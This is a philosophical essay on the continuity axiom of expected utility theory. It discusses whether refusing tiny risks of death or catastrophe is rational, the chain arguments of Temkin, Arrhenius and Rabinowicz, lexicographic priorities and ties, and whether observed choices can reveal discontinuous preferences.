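Even if it is reasonable to accept a tiny risk, it may not be irrational to refuse it. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* discusses a well-off person who won't risk losing everything for a chance of an extra dollar. A common reply is that taking such a risk may well be reasonable if its probability is, say, 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The paper grants that this may be true, but points out that the question is whether refusing the risk must be unreasonable. The same applies to paying a cent to avoid such a risk. Perhaps the linear agent and Alchian's chooser are both rational, and rationality doesn't settle how much worse death is than losing a cent.

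The argument is more persuasive if we can measure strength of preference without using lotteries. Consider the person from the first section who takes $10,000,000 for certain over a gamble that almost certainly pays $10,000,020 but might pay nothing. Suppose they also say that no $20 step between nothing and $10,000,000 matters to them more than a thousand times as much as the extra $20. There are 500,000 such steps, so losing everything is at most 500 million times as bad for them as missing the extra $20. If they weigh risks in proportion to how much they say the outcomes matter, they should accept the gamble when the chance of getting nothing is about one in a billion. If they would pay a dollar to remove that risk however small it became, they would be treating the loss as infinitely worse than they believe it is.

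Here the payment seems to be a mistake by the person's own standards. But this criticism depends on their judgements about the steps, and on the assumption that these judgements should determine how they weigh risks. Someone who denied that assumption could still insist on certainty. Alchian's chooser can also reject the judgements themselves, since they don't regard death as a finite series of losses each comparable to losing a candy bar. They think it is worse than any number of such losses, and they pay accordingly. The Lexi-Pessimist Pump vividly illustrates what they would pay, but it gives them no reason to think they have paid too much.

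## Does accepting tiny risks of death for small gains support continuity?

A defender of continuity could reply that almost nobody lives like Alchian's chooser. People take small risks with their lives every day for small gains, so perhaps they already accept the axiom, even if they say otherwise about candy bars.

### The intuition and the usual reply

Others have discussed cases similar to Alchian's. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discuss the risk of death in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). In Stefánsson's version, you enjoy a high level of well-being throughout your life, and you could have a slightly better life by accepting some risk of being killed. The philosopher Larry Temkin gave an example in 2001 that doesn't involve death. You will earn more than a million dollars a year for life, and you could earn one more dollar a year by accepting some risk of a lifetime with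 no income. Temkin thinks the extra dollar isn't worth any such risk, however small.

Defenders of continuity usually reply that people already accept tiny risks of death for small gains. Fallenstein, in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, considers a choice between $40 for certain and $50 with a tiny risk of dying today. Some critics think no sane person would choose the $50. Fallenstein answers, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, that people show a preference for the $50 whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10. Stefánsson's example is going back across a road to pick up a £5 note.

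We can put numbers on the extra mile. Governments use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. If each of a million people would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that is the value of a statistical life for the group. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current figure at $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, a gain of $10 compensates for a risk of

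10 / 14,200,000 = 1 in 1,420,000.

The extra mile is much safer than this. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or one death per 91 million miles. That count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, so the driver's own risk is lower. At the official rate, a 1-in-91-million risk of death costs about 16 cents, so driving a mile to save $10 is well worth the risk, leaving aside fuel and time.

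### What the everyday cases establish

The reply refutes the claim that no sane person would risk death for $10. Someone who knowingly accepts a 1-in-91-million risk of death for $10 treats death as less than 91 million times as bad as missing out on the money, so their preferences between gaining $10, the status quo and death seem to satisfy the axiom.

But the axiom applies to every three outcomes that an agent ranks in order, so a single exception violates it. A parent might cross the road for £5 but refuse to expose their child to any additional risk for any sum. Temkin's millionaire might drive an extra mile to save $10 but refuse to take any risk of a lifetime in poverty to gain another dollar a year.

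It is also unclear how much of this behaviour reflects a preference about risk. As Stefánsson notes, the possibility of being killed may not occur to people when they cross the road. An experiment suggests that people often choose differently when they have to think about it. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky 2011) reports that in 1998 the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics were asked by email to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Would they swallow one if they would receive a million francs (€152,450) for surviving? Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused. When the researchers repeated the question in 2009, 77 out of 120 refused.

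At the American rate, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is the risk of driving about 150 metres. Most of the people who refused the pill presumably travelled further than that by car for much less than €152,450. One participant who had refused in 1998 accepted in 2009, explaining that they took much bigger risks in everyday life without such a high reward. But among the 57 people who answered both times, only three changed from refusing to accepting, while twelve did the opposite. Two of the twelve mentioned their children.

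The answers don't show that the refusers violate continuity either. Chanel and Chichilnisky argue that expected utility theory can't handle catastrophic events like death, because on that theory each refuser must value their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output in 1998. That figure is astonishing but finite, and the researchers asked about only one probability. One of those who switched to refusing wrote that they were now married with twins and wanted nothing more. If that is literally true, this person doesn't prefer the money to the status quo, and the axiom doesn't apply to their choice. The questions were also hypothetical. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that everyday behaviour reveals what people would prefer if they considered the risk.

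Another difficulty is that the alternative to an everyday risk is rarely safe. Continuity compares a gamble with a middle outcome that is certain, but staying at home doesn't guarantee survival, and $10 can buy some safety. If safety costs $14.2 million per expected life saved, then $10 buys a reduction in risk 64 times as large as the risk of driving the extra mile. So even an agent that puts survival strictly before money should drive the mile if it spends the $10 on safety. Most people spend the money on something else, which is some evidence that they don't put survival first, but we can't infer this from the drive alone.

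Finally, as the previous section noted, taking a tiny risk can be reasonable even if refusing it would not be irrational. The official value of a statistical life doesn't change this. A transport department needs a finite figure to divide its budget between roads. That figure describes roughly what people will pay for safety, and it doesn't imply that someone who would pay more is unreasonable.

### From neighbouring outcomes to distant ones

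A stronger argument starts from small losses, for which almost everyone accepts continuity. Temkin's millionaire would presumably accept some risk of losing one dollar a year for a good enough chance of gaining one. The same seems true of someone with an income of $999,999, or $999,998, and so on down to nothing. If the axiom holds for any three neighbouring incomes, perhaps it must also hold for the two highest incomes and the lowest.

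Temkin tried to prove this and took the result as a problem for expected utility theory. He saw the transitivity of "better than" as one possible source of the problem. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, found a flaw in the proof. Temkin assumes that each outcome has a real-valued utility and that a lottery is as good as its expected utility. As we saw in the second section, these assumptions already imply continuity in every case, so Temkin didn't need the chain of incomes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a better proof that doesn't assume utilities. It uses transitivity and the part of independence that lets us swap equally good prizes.

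To see how their proof works, suppose that a chain of ten outcomes runs from 1, the worst, to 10, the best, and that each step down is ten times as large as the step above it. This means that each outcome from 2 to 9 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10/11 chance of the next better outcome and a 1/11 chance of the next worse one. The possible loss is ten times the possible gain, so the gain has to be ten times as likely.

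Outcome 9 is therefore as good as a 10/11 chance of 10 and a 1/11 chance of 8. But 8 is as good as a 10/11 chance of 9 and a 1/11 chance of 7. If we replace 8 with this second gamble, we get

- a 110/121 chance of outcome 10,
- a 10/121 chance of outcome 9, and
- a 1/121 chance of outcome 7.

This lottery is still exactly as good as outcome 9. We can replace 7 in the same way, then 6, and so on down to 2. The best possible result of the final lottery is outcome 10, and the probability of outcome 1 is (1/11)⁸, or 1 in 214,358,881. So the agent is willing to give up outcome 9 for a lottery that is at best slightly better and might end in disaster.

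Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that this argument doesn't quite establish continuity, because the final lottery also contains outcomes from the middle of the chain. *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom* (Jensen 2012) gives a stronger result. According to Stefánsson, work by these three philosophers shows that, given transitivity and independence, continuity for neighbouring outcomes implies the full axiom.

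We can see why from the lottery with 121 equal parts. The whole lottery is as good as outcome 9, and ten of its parts give outcome 9. By independence, the other 111 parts must together be as good as outcome 9, since otherwise they would make the whole lottery better or worse than outcome 9. Of those 111 parts, 110 give outcome 10 and one gives outcome 7. So to move from outcome 9 to outcome 10, the agent will accept a 1-in-111 risk of outcome 7. Continuing down the chain gives the following risks.

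| Worst outcome of the gamble | Loss from outcome 9, where the step from 9 to 10 is 1 | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 7 | 110 | 1 in 111 |
| 6 | 1,110 | 1 in 1,111 |
| 5 | 11,110 | 1 in 11,111 |
| 4 | 111,110 | 1 in 111,111 |
| 3 | 1,111,110 | 1 in 1,111,111 |
| 2 | 11,111,110 | 1 in 11,111,111 |
| 1 | 111,111,110 | 1 in 111,111,111 |

At the risk in the last column, the agent is indifferent between the gamble and keeping outcome 9. If outcome 1 is death, this agent is more cautious than most people. It would drive four-fifths of a mile at the American fatality rate to move from outcome 9 to outcome 10, but not a full mile. If each step were a thousand times as large as the one above, the acceptable risk of outcome 1 would be about 1 in 10²⁴. We can make that risk as small as we like by adding steps or increasing the ratio between them, but no finite chain of this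 kind brings it to zero.

So an agent with transitive and independent preferences can't satisfy continuity for every three neighbouring outcomes and violate it only in extreme cases. If it refuses any risk of outcome 1, however small, to move from outcome 9 to outcome 10, then somewhere in the chain it must also refuse any risk of moving down one step, however small, for a chance of moving up one.

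### Doing without independence

People who reject independence can resist this proof at the step where it swaps one prize for an equally good one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point to cases like Allais's, in which someone finds $1,000 for certain just as good as a 90 per cent chance of $3,000, but prefers the risky prize when a coin must land heads for them to get either one.

This objection is weaker than it looks. The prizes in Allais's problem are far apart, but another version of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's proof replaces outcomes only with gambles between their two neighbours. They also have a proof that swaps no prizes at all and assumes that continuity for small differences applies to lotteries as well as outcomes.

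In the chain of ten, outcome 2 is as good as some gamble between 3 and 1. Since outcome 2 is only slightly worse than 3, so is the gamble. We can then apply the assumption again to outcome 4, outcome 3 and the gamble, so 3 is as good as some lottery between 4 and the gamble, and that lottery includes a risk of outcome 1. Repeating this up the chain, we find that 9 is as good as some lottery that at best gives 10 and might give 1.

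Stefánsson's trade-off argument, which the second section applied to an income of £40,000, doesn't need independence either. The agent starts with an acceptable risk of outcome 8 and exchanges it for a smaller risk of outcome 7, then a still smaller risk of outcome 6, and so on down to outcome 1. The risks needn't follow the pattern in the table. They only have to stay above zero, and transitivity then connects the last gamble to outcome 9.

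So rejecting independence isn't enough to preserve the intuition against continuity. Someone who wants to keep both that intuition and transitivity has to say where in the chain the trades stop.

### Can a chain reach death?

Alchian's chooser from the second section could reply that no series of small losses leads to death, since even the step from the worst injury to death is large. This reply is less convincing if the chooser loses days of life instead of suffering injuries. Suppose they expect to live another 50 years, or about 18,250 days, and we compare that life with one that is a day shorter, then two days shorter, and so on until they die today. Each life is only slightly worse than the one before.

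Suppose the chooser would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing the last of those days for a second candy bar. If every day matters equally to them, they should also accept a risk of dying today of about 1 in 182 million for it. They might value some days much more than others, perhaps because they want to see their children grow up. The acceptable risk would then be lower, but still above zero as long as no day is infinitely more valuable than another.

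The chooser can still refuse, saying that a candy bar isn't worth any risk to even one day of life. This is consistent, but it sounds less sensible than refusing to risk sudden death. Or they might say that dying within the next week, for example, would be a catastrophe of a different kind because they would have no time to say goodbye. They would then need a threshold here too, accepting some risk of losing most of the 50 years but no additional risk of dying within that week.

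### A sharp threshold

Stefánsson shows how to state such a threshold by dividing the outcomes into catastrophic and non-catastrophic ones. Continuity for neighbours then applies only if none of the three outcomes is catastrophic, so the trades that make the bad prize worse stop at the last non-catastrophic outcome. If only outcome 1 is catastrophic, continuity holds among outcomes 2 to 10. An agent could accept every risk in the table down to a 1-in-11,111,111 risk of outcome 2 and still refuse every risk of outcome 1.

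That may seem reasonable when the last step is by far the largest, as it is in this chain. It is harder to accept in Temkin's chain, where every step is a dollar. Suppose an agent draws the line at $10,000 a year, ranks lotteries by their expected shortfall below that line, and breaks ties by expected income. This ranking is a form of lexicographic expected utility, so it satisfies every axiom except continuity.

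Falling one dollar below $10,000 matters more to this agent than any gain above it. With an income of $1,000,000, it would accept a risk of up to 1 in 990,001 of falling to $10,000 in exchange for one more dollar a year, but no risk of falling to $9,999. With an income of $10,000, it would turn down a gamble that almost certainly pays $1,000,000 a year but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of paying $9,999.

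Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend thresholds by appealing to categories like "satisfactory". Someone who is sure of a satisfactory life may reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a small improvement, even if the two lives are close in value. They credit the philosopher Peter Vallentyne with the objection that it seems irrational to give the category so much weight when the outcomes differ only slightly.

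The defence also requires the category to matter infinitely, not just a great deal. Suppose falling below $10,000 is as bad for someone as losing an extra $100,000 a year. They care a great deal about staying above the line, but at $10,000 they should still accept a risk of about 1 in 100,000 of falling a dollar below it to gain a dollar. To violate continuity, they would have to regard crossing the line as infinitely worse than any loss above it. A satisfactory life plausibly has special importance, but it is much less plausible that one dollar a year could make an infinite difference. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves doubt that Temkin's chain contains a step of infinite value, since income stands for things like food, housing and travel, none of which seems to take absolute priority over the others.

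### Accepting the risk only for large gains

Many people would refuse any risk of death for a candy bar but accept some risk for a large enough gain. Stefánsson proposes a condition called distance continuity, which permits this. Under this condition, a gain can compensate for some risk of catastrophe if and only if the gain is large enough. In a toy example with ten outcomes ranked from worst to best, only outcome 1 is catastrophic, and a gain is large enough if it spans at least seven steps. The agent will accept some risk of outcome 1 to go from 2 to 9, from 2 to 10 or from 3 to 10, but none to go from 9 to 10.

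This is probably closer to most people's view than an absolute refusal is. Stefánsson thinks that rejecting every risk of catastrophe, no matter how large the possible gain, is too extreme, though some people's intuition against continuity may be that extreme.

But someone who accepts independence can't adopt this compromise. Suppose you would gladly accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of outcome 1, with outcome 10 otherwise, in place of outcome 3. Suppose also that outcome 9 is exactly as good to you as a ticket with a 99 per cent chance of outcome 10 and a 1 per cent chance of outcome 3. If you hold the ticket and plan to take the gamble should you get outcome 3, you face a 1-in-100,000 risk of outcome 1, with outcome 10 otherwise. By independence, this is better than the ticket alone, because you have replaced outcome 3 with something you prefer. It must therefore also be better than outcome 9. Yet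 under the compromise, you refuse any risk of outcome 1 to move from 9 to 10.

Your preferences now have the same structure as those of the gambler in the money pump for independence. You would like the ticket less if you knew that someone would offer you the gamble when the ticket yielded outcome 3, because you know you would accept. So you would pay a little to prevent an offer that you would later be glad to receive. Stefánsson rejects independence on other grounds and can accept the condition. But an agent that adopts it loses the immunity to sure loss that an agent violating only continuity has.

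The compromise also has a problem with repeated risks. Suppose you receive a million separate offers of $1, each with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. Accepting all of them would earn you $1 million at a total risk of about one in a million. If you refuse every risk of death for $1 but would accept a one-in-a-million risk for $1 million, you end up with nothing, even though you would rather accept all the offers than none. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, who discuss a similar problem, reply that a decision can be reasonable on its own even if it would be unreasonable as a policy. This may excuse a single refusal, but someone who knows that all the offers are coming has to choose a policy. An agent that puts survival strictly first is more extreme, but it avoids the conflict because it would also refuse all the offers as a package.

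### A vague threshold

It might seem unfair to demand an exact threshold, since nobody thinks that life becomes unsatisfactory at precisely $9,999 a year. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare the argument from neighbouring outcomes to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but if we accept this for every grain, we must conclude that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, continuity may seem plausible for each set of three neighbouring incomes only because there is no definite place where it fails.

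On one theory of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Each precise definition of "satisfactory" puts the line somewhere in the chain. So if any risk of crossing that line is unacceptable for a small gain, continuity definitely fails somewhere in the chain, although there is no particular point where it definitely fails. This explains how the principle about neighbours could be false and still look true. But we still have to assume that crossing the line makes an infinite difference, so this doesn't show that the principle is false.

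Vagueness is also harder to tolerate in preferences than in descriptions. We can decline to say whether a pile of sand is a heap, but someone with $10,000 a year who is offered a gamble must accept or refuse it. If they neither have a preference nor are indifferent in the unclear cases, they violate completeness. If they pick a precise cutoff to choose by, they are back to a sharp threshold, with the same consequences for single dollars.

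The same problem arises for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, which Stefánsson mentions. The rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as any event that prematurely wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or causes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its prospects for a good future. A planner who follows the rule violates continuity, because they would accept no increase in the risk of such a catastrophe to give one person an extra minute of happy life.

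Extinction may look like a sharp line, but a "drastic" loss does not, because the future could lose any fraction of its potential. If the planner draws the line at an exact fraction, the tiny loss that crosses it matters infinitely more than the one just before. The planner can avoid this jump by letting the importance of each further loss rise steeply but never infinitely. Continuity then holds for neighbouring outcomes, and if the planner's preferences are also transitive and independent, some risk of extinction is worth taking for the extra minute.

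## Do an agent's lower-priority goals ever affect what it does?

A planner who follows the maxipok rule may also want people to live longer and happier lives. But this goal can affect the choice between two policies only if both carry exactly the same risk of existential catastrophe. In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein argues that such ties are extremely rare, and that a limited reasoner who seems to have found one should check again. If this is right, the planner's lower-priority goals have almost no effect on the planner's choices, and neither does giving up the continuity axiom.

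### The "much better" relation

Fallenstein gives the example of someone who wants to save lives but puts preventing endless torture first. To separate this person's two concerns, Fallenstein defines a stronger relation than preference. Plan X is much better than plan Y, written X ≫ Y, if for some ε > 0 the person still prefers X after we change any of the probabilities in either plan by less than ε.

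Suppose plan X saves nobody. Plan Y saves a million lives, but its chance of endless torture is higher by one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). An agent whose first priority is avoiding endless torture prefers X. The agent still prefers X if each plan's chance of torture changes by less than half that amount, because X remains safer. In that sense X is much better than Y for this agent, and the million lives make no difference to the choice.

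If the two plans carry the same chance of torture, the person prefers Y because it saves a million lives. But Y isn't much better than X, since the slightest increase in Y's chance of torture would reverse the preference.

By contrast, someone might consider endless torture finitely bad, say 10²⁰ times as bad as one death. For them, an extra 10⁻¹⁵ chance of torture is as bad as 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 100,000 deaths, so they choose to save the million.

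Fallenstein proves that if an agent's preferences over finitely many outcomes are complete, transitive and independent, there is an ordinary utility function u such that

X ≫ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is greater than that of Y.

The "much better" relation therefore satisfies continuity even if the agent's preferences don't. Fallenstein did not expect the result to be new. Lexicographic expected utility already represents the agent's preferences with an ordered list of utility functions, and u is the first function in that list.

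As in the proof about the car, the boat and the bicycle, each outcome has a cutoff at which the agent starts to prefer a mixture of the best and worst outcomes over it. Without continuity, the agent may not be indifferent at the cutoff, but Fallenstein doesn't need it to be and uses the cutoff as the outcome's utility.

Suppose X has a higher expected utility than Y. Replace each outcome in X with a mixture of the best and worst outcomes in which the chance of the best is slightly below that outcome's cutoff. Do the same for Y, but with the chance slightly above the cutoff. (If an outcome in X has a cutoff of 0, use the worst outcome itself, and if an outcome in Y has a cutoff of 1, use the best.) These replacements can't make X better or Y worse. If they are small enough, X still gives the higher total chance of the best outcome, so the agent must have preferred the original X to the original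 Y. X also keeps the higher expected utility after any small enough change to the probabilities in X and Y, so X is much better than Y. If the expected utilities are equal, we can reverse any preference for X by mixing a little of the worst outcome into X and a little of the best into Y.

For Alchian's chooser, u is 0 for death and 1 for both one candy bar and two. This correctly describes which outcomes are much better than others for the chooser, because they won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. It isn't a full description of their preferences, because they still prefer two bars to one.

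### Why unrelated plans rarely tie

We can draw any lottery over three outcomes as a point in a triangle, here with corners for endless torture, a million lives saved, and neither. The person's top-priority utility depends only on the chance of torture, so two lotteries tie on it when they lie on the same line parallel to the side opposite the torture corner.

Suppose one plan carries a 20 per cent chance of torture, and we pick a second plan at random, so that regions of equal area are equally likely. The probability that the two chances of torture differ by less than 1 in 1,000 is 0.32 per cent, and the probability that they differ by less than 1 in a million is 0.00032 per cent. The probability of an exact tie is zero, because the plans that tie with the first form a line, which has no area.

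More outcomes don't make ties more common. With four outcomes, the lotteries fill a tetrahedron and the ties form flat slices through it, which have no volume. In general, the set of lotteries that tie with a given one has at least one fewer dimension than the set of all lotteries.

A third priority is even less likely to matter, because it requires a tie on two utilities. In the triangle it can never matter, because a line of ties for the first utility meets a line of ties for the second at only one point, so two different lotteries can't tie on both. More generally, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) state in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* that with n outcomes, an agent never needs more than n − 1 utilities.

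Ties are rare between plans picked at random from the triangle. But people usually compare plans that share most of their possible consequences, and such plans can tie much more often.

### Refining the estimate

Real agents also work with rough probabilities. As Fallenstein points out, we give heads and tails the same probability even though careful study might reveal that one side is slightly heavier. If we treat more complicated questions the same way, many plans will seem to tie on the top goal.

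Fallenstein replies that the agent still shouldn't turn to its second goal. Even if the agent expects another tie, a better calculation might reveal a difference in the chance of torture and let it reduce that risk. For this agent, any chance of doing so outweighs any finite number of lives, so it should use its remaining computing power to improve its estimate of the top utility.

An earlier essay on the same forum, *VNM expected utility theory*, makes a similar argument about someone who prefers one colour of socks to another but values immortality infinitely more. If two purchases seem to give the same chance of immortality, this person should usually "keep thinking". The essay allows an exception for deadlines, such as when two eBay auctions for socks are about to close at the same time.

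Deadlines matter because thinking can itself affect the top goal. Suppose two plans seem to carry the same chance of torture, and another week of calculation has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a difference of 10⁻¹⁸. Without the calculation, the agent would pick the safer plan half the time anyway. So the week reduces the expected chance of torture by

½ × 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁸ = 5 × 10⁻²¹.

The agent should spend the week calculating even if a million people die in the meantime. But if the delay itself would add 10⁻²⁰ to the chance of torture, the agent should stop and choose the plan that saves more lives.

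If an agent wants above all to prevent endless torture, it can probably do more by studying the largest sources of risk than by comparing two nearly identical plans. It can't study everything, so it will leave many apparent ties unresolved. When its current estimates give two plans the same expected top utility, it can choose the one that better serves its second goal without any expected loss to the first. So the refinement argument gives the agent a reason to devote nearly all its effort to the top goal, but the second goal can still decide many of its choices.

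### Where exact ties come from

Some options would remain tied on survival no matter how carefully the agent calculated its chances. Suppose the survival-first agent can choose between two free life insurance policies, one that pays its family $100,000 when it dies and one that pays $200,000. The agent may have no idea how likely it is to die this year, but the probability is the same under both policies because they differ only in what happens to the money. A better estimate would change both probabilities by the same amount, so the policies would still be tied.

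One could object that almost any choice might affect the top goal somehow. For example, the larger payout might give a relative a motive for murder. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) develops this kind of objection against theories in which some reasons outweigh any quantity of lesser goods. One target is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no amount of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music.

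Huemer imagines a donor choosing between a charity that relieves poverty and an art school that might produce a masterpiece. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority over relieving poverty, the donor should support the school however small the chance is. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training and money, so funding such training could use up all charitable money and leave none for people whose lives are barely worth living.

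The example works because we know which donation makes a masterpiece more likely. The top goal settles a choice only when the options differ in their chances of achieving it. Red socks might shorten your life, and so might green ones. If you have no evidence either way, you can reasonably give both the same probability and choose the colour you like. This tie depends partly on ignorance, since a chemist might discover that one of the dyes is slightly more toxic. An agent that puts survival first should pay for the chemist's report only if no other use of the money would improve its chance of survival more.

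Symmetry can also produce ties that further study is unlikely to break. Suppose a survival-first agent can choose one of two tickets in a raffle for a cure, and one ticket comes with a free meal. If the raffle is fair, both tickets are equally likely to win, so the agent should take the one with the meal. Even if the raffle is unfair, the agent has no reason to expect it to favour the ticket without the meal.

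Ties are more common when the top goal is something an agent can fully achieve. Whitfield, in *The Priority of Liberty*, quotes the philosopher John Rawls's definition of lexical priority, on which a principle takes effect only when the earlier ones are "either fully met or do not apply". If two tax laws both respect everyone's basic liberties, a lower principle can decide between them. By contrast, someone who wants to save as many lives as possible can nearly always find a way to save more.

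Blume and colleagues describe a similar model by the economist John Chipman, in which an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. The investor's first utility is 0 for ruin and 1 for every other level of wealth. If several portfolios carry no risk of ruin, the investor chooses the one with the highest expected wealth. Blume and colleagues add that we can represent any preference for meeting a constraint this way.

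But in practice, we can rarely be certain that a constraint will hold. Even a cautious portfolio might fail in an unprecedented crisis, and a good law might lead to an abuse nobody foresaw. If the agent counts every such possibility, most of these ties disappear. They remain in models that list only a few outcomes, and for agents that round very small probabilities to zero.

Rounding can depend on details that have nothing to do with what the agent values. A computer that stores the chance of survival in the standard 64-bit format can't distinguish a 1-in-10¹⁷ risk of death from no risk, because it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1. If it stores the chance of death instead, it can distinguish them. The same lexicographic rule, with safety ranked above money, would decide by money in the first case and by safety in the second.

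### Treating near-ties as ties

We could give lower-priority goals more influence by letting the agent ignore small differences in how well options meet its top goal. For example, it might treat two options as equally safe if their risks of death differ by less than one in a million. Suppose it has these three options.

| Option | Risk of death | Money |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | $1,000 |
| B | 0.6 in a million | $2,000 |
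| C | 1.2 in a million | $3,000 |

On safety alone, the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by 1.2 in a million. Its indifference is therefore intransitive.

The problem gets worse when the agent uses money to break the apparent ties. It prefers B to A and C to B, because it ignores the small differences in risk and takes the extra $1,000. But it also prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between them is too large to ignore, so its preferences form a cycle.

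An exploiter can use this cycle as the dean used the professor's. The exploiter asks an agent that has A to pay to keep it, then offers C and finally B. The agent expects to end up with C unless it pays, and it regards C as too dangerous, so it will pay almost all of its $1,000 to keep A. An agent that violates only continuity never loses money this way.

Fixed categories would avoid the cycle. The agent could treat all risks below one in a million as equal, all risks from one to two in a million as equal, and so on. A and B would then count as equally safe, and C as more dangerous than either. But this rule violates independence. Suppose one option has a risk of 0.8 in a million, and another has a risk of 1.2 in a million but pays more. The agent prefers the first because it falls in a safer category. Mixing each option half and half with the same riskless option reduces the risks to 0.4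 and 0.6 in a million. Both now fall in the lowest category, so the agent prefers the mixture that pays more.

Huemer describes a related difficulty for anyone who ignores small probabilities. A donor has $20,000 and meets two struggling artists, each of whom needs $10,000 to continue working. Suppose the donor puts a masterpiece ahead of poverty relief only when the chance of producing one is at least 10 per cent, and each artist has an independent 9 per cent chance. Considered separately, neither gift takes priority over poverty relief. But together they have about a 17 per cent chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so the donor should make both. Whether the donor should help the artists therefore depends on whether we describe the donation as one gift or two.

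Huemer concludes that it is simplest to give up infinite priorities and weigh every reason in proportion to its probability. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that theories with such priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk. The examples here are a problem for agents that ignore small differences, but they don't rule out the stricter policy of letting every difference in the top goal decide the choice.

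### Does this count against discontinuous preferences?

Fallenstein doubts that people would keep discontinuous preferences after reflection, because ties are rare. Someone who believes they care a great deal about saving lives would discover that lives almost never affect what they do. One reader of the essay offered a starker choice between the certain destruction of all intelligent life and an unimaginably small chance of endless torture, with humanity otherwise living on happily. The reader found certain destruction obviously worse.

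If you agree, you probably don't want to give the prevention of torture absolute priority. But someone who prefers destruction hasn't necessarily made a mistake in reasoning. They might find the choice terrible and still think it right, given how bad endless torture would be.

An unattractive implication is also hard to treat as proof of irrationality, because every alternative may have one. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpalatable features. Some theories require us to pass up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, some require us to risk arbitrarily great gains for a minute chance of something enormous, and the rest violate transitivity.

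Fallenstein's other conclusion, that assuming continuity makes almost no practical difference, depends on how often ties occur. An agent that maximises u alone is indifferent between the two life insurance policies, so it might leave its family $100,000 when it could have left them $200,000. A planner that considers only the chance of torture might let a million people die without reducing that chance at all. Using the second goal to break ties would prevent these losses without compromising the first goal.

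*VNM expected utility theory* tries to keep lower-priority goals by using different utility functions in different contexts. When immortality is at stake, the colour of your socks has no effect on utility. When you are only choosing between socks and ice cream, you can use another utility function that includes your preferences about them. Each function satisfies continuity within its own context. But an agent that uses the second function only when the first gives a tie follows lexicographic expected utility, so its overall preferences are still discontinuous.

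There is a more serious problem with treating the assumption as harmless. The utility u satisfies continuity in the candy case only because it assigns one bar the same value as two. The axiom applies when the agent prefers A to B and B to C, so it doesn't constrain an agent here that doesn't prefer two bars to one. Such an agent still refuses every risk of death for the second bar, as Alchian's chooser does.

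A defender of continuity as a norm instead wants the chooser to keep preferring two bars to one and to accept some tiny risk of death for the second bar. That would change what the chooser does when the risks differ, so that there is no tie. The rarity of ties gives the chooser no reason to make that change.

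## Can any observation reveal a discontinuous preference?

Alchian's chooser and an ordinary expected utility maximiser may disagree only about risks of death far smaller than one in a million. Suppose we try to tell them apart by offering choices and recording the answers. However many choices we offer, the answers of an agent that violates only continuity will also fit some agent that satisfies it.

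### Fitting an ordinary agent to the record

Take the survival-first agent, whose first utility u₁ is 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, and whose second utility u₂ is money in dollars. We record finitely many choices, each from a finite menu of lotteries. Then we give every outcome a single utility,

v = u₁ + w·u₂,

where the weight w is some positive number. Anyone who maximises the expectation of v satisfies all four axioms. We need a weight at which such a person would have made every choice in the record.

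Let d₁ be the expected u₁ of a lottery the agent chose minus that of one it turned down, and let d₂ be the same difference for u₂. The difference in expected v is then d₁ + w·d₂.

- If d₁ = 0, the agent decided by money, so d₂ is zero or positive, and so is the sum.
- If d₁ is positive and d₂ isn't negative, the sum is positive at any weight.
- If d₁ is positive and d₂ is negative, the agent gave up money for safety. The sum is positive as long as w is smaller than d₁/|d₂|.

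Only choices to give up money for safety set an upper bound on the weight. A finite record contains finitely many such choices, and each sets a bound above zero, so the lowest bound is also above zero. Any positive weight below that bound yields every choice in the record.

Suppose every non-zero gap in survival is at least one in a million and every gap in money is at most $1,000. Every ceiling is then at least 10⁻⁶/10³ = 10⁻⁹, so any positive weight below one in a billion works. At a weight of half a billionth, the ordinary agent values survival at $2 billion.

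A further offer can separate the two agents. If we offer each $1 to take a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, the ordinary agent accepts, because it would pay only a fifth of a cent to avoid the risk. The survival-first agent refuses. But an ordinary agent with a weight below 10⁻¹² would also refuse, so it fits the record with this refusal added. The table shows how the weight shrinks if we keep the $1,000 limit on money.

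| Smallest non-zero gap in survival | Weights that always work | Implied value of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Below 10⁻⁶ | Over $1 million |
| 1 in a million | Below 10⁻⁹ | Over $1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | Below 10⁻¹² | Over $1 trillion |

No single weight fits all the choices the agent could make, since there is always a finer gap in survival to test.

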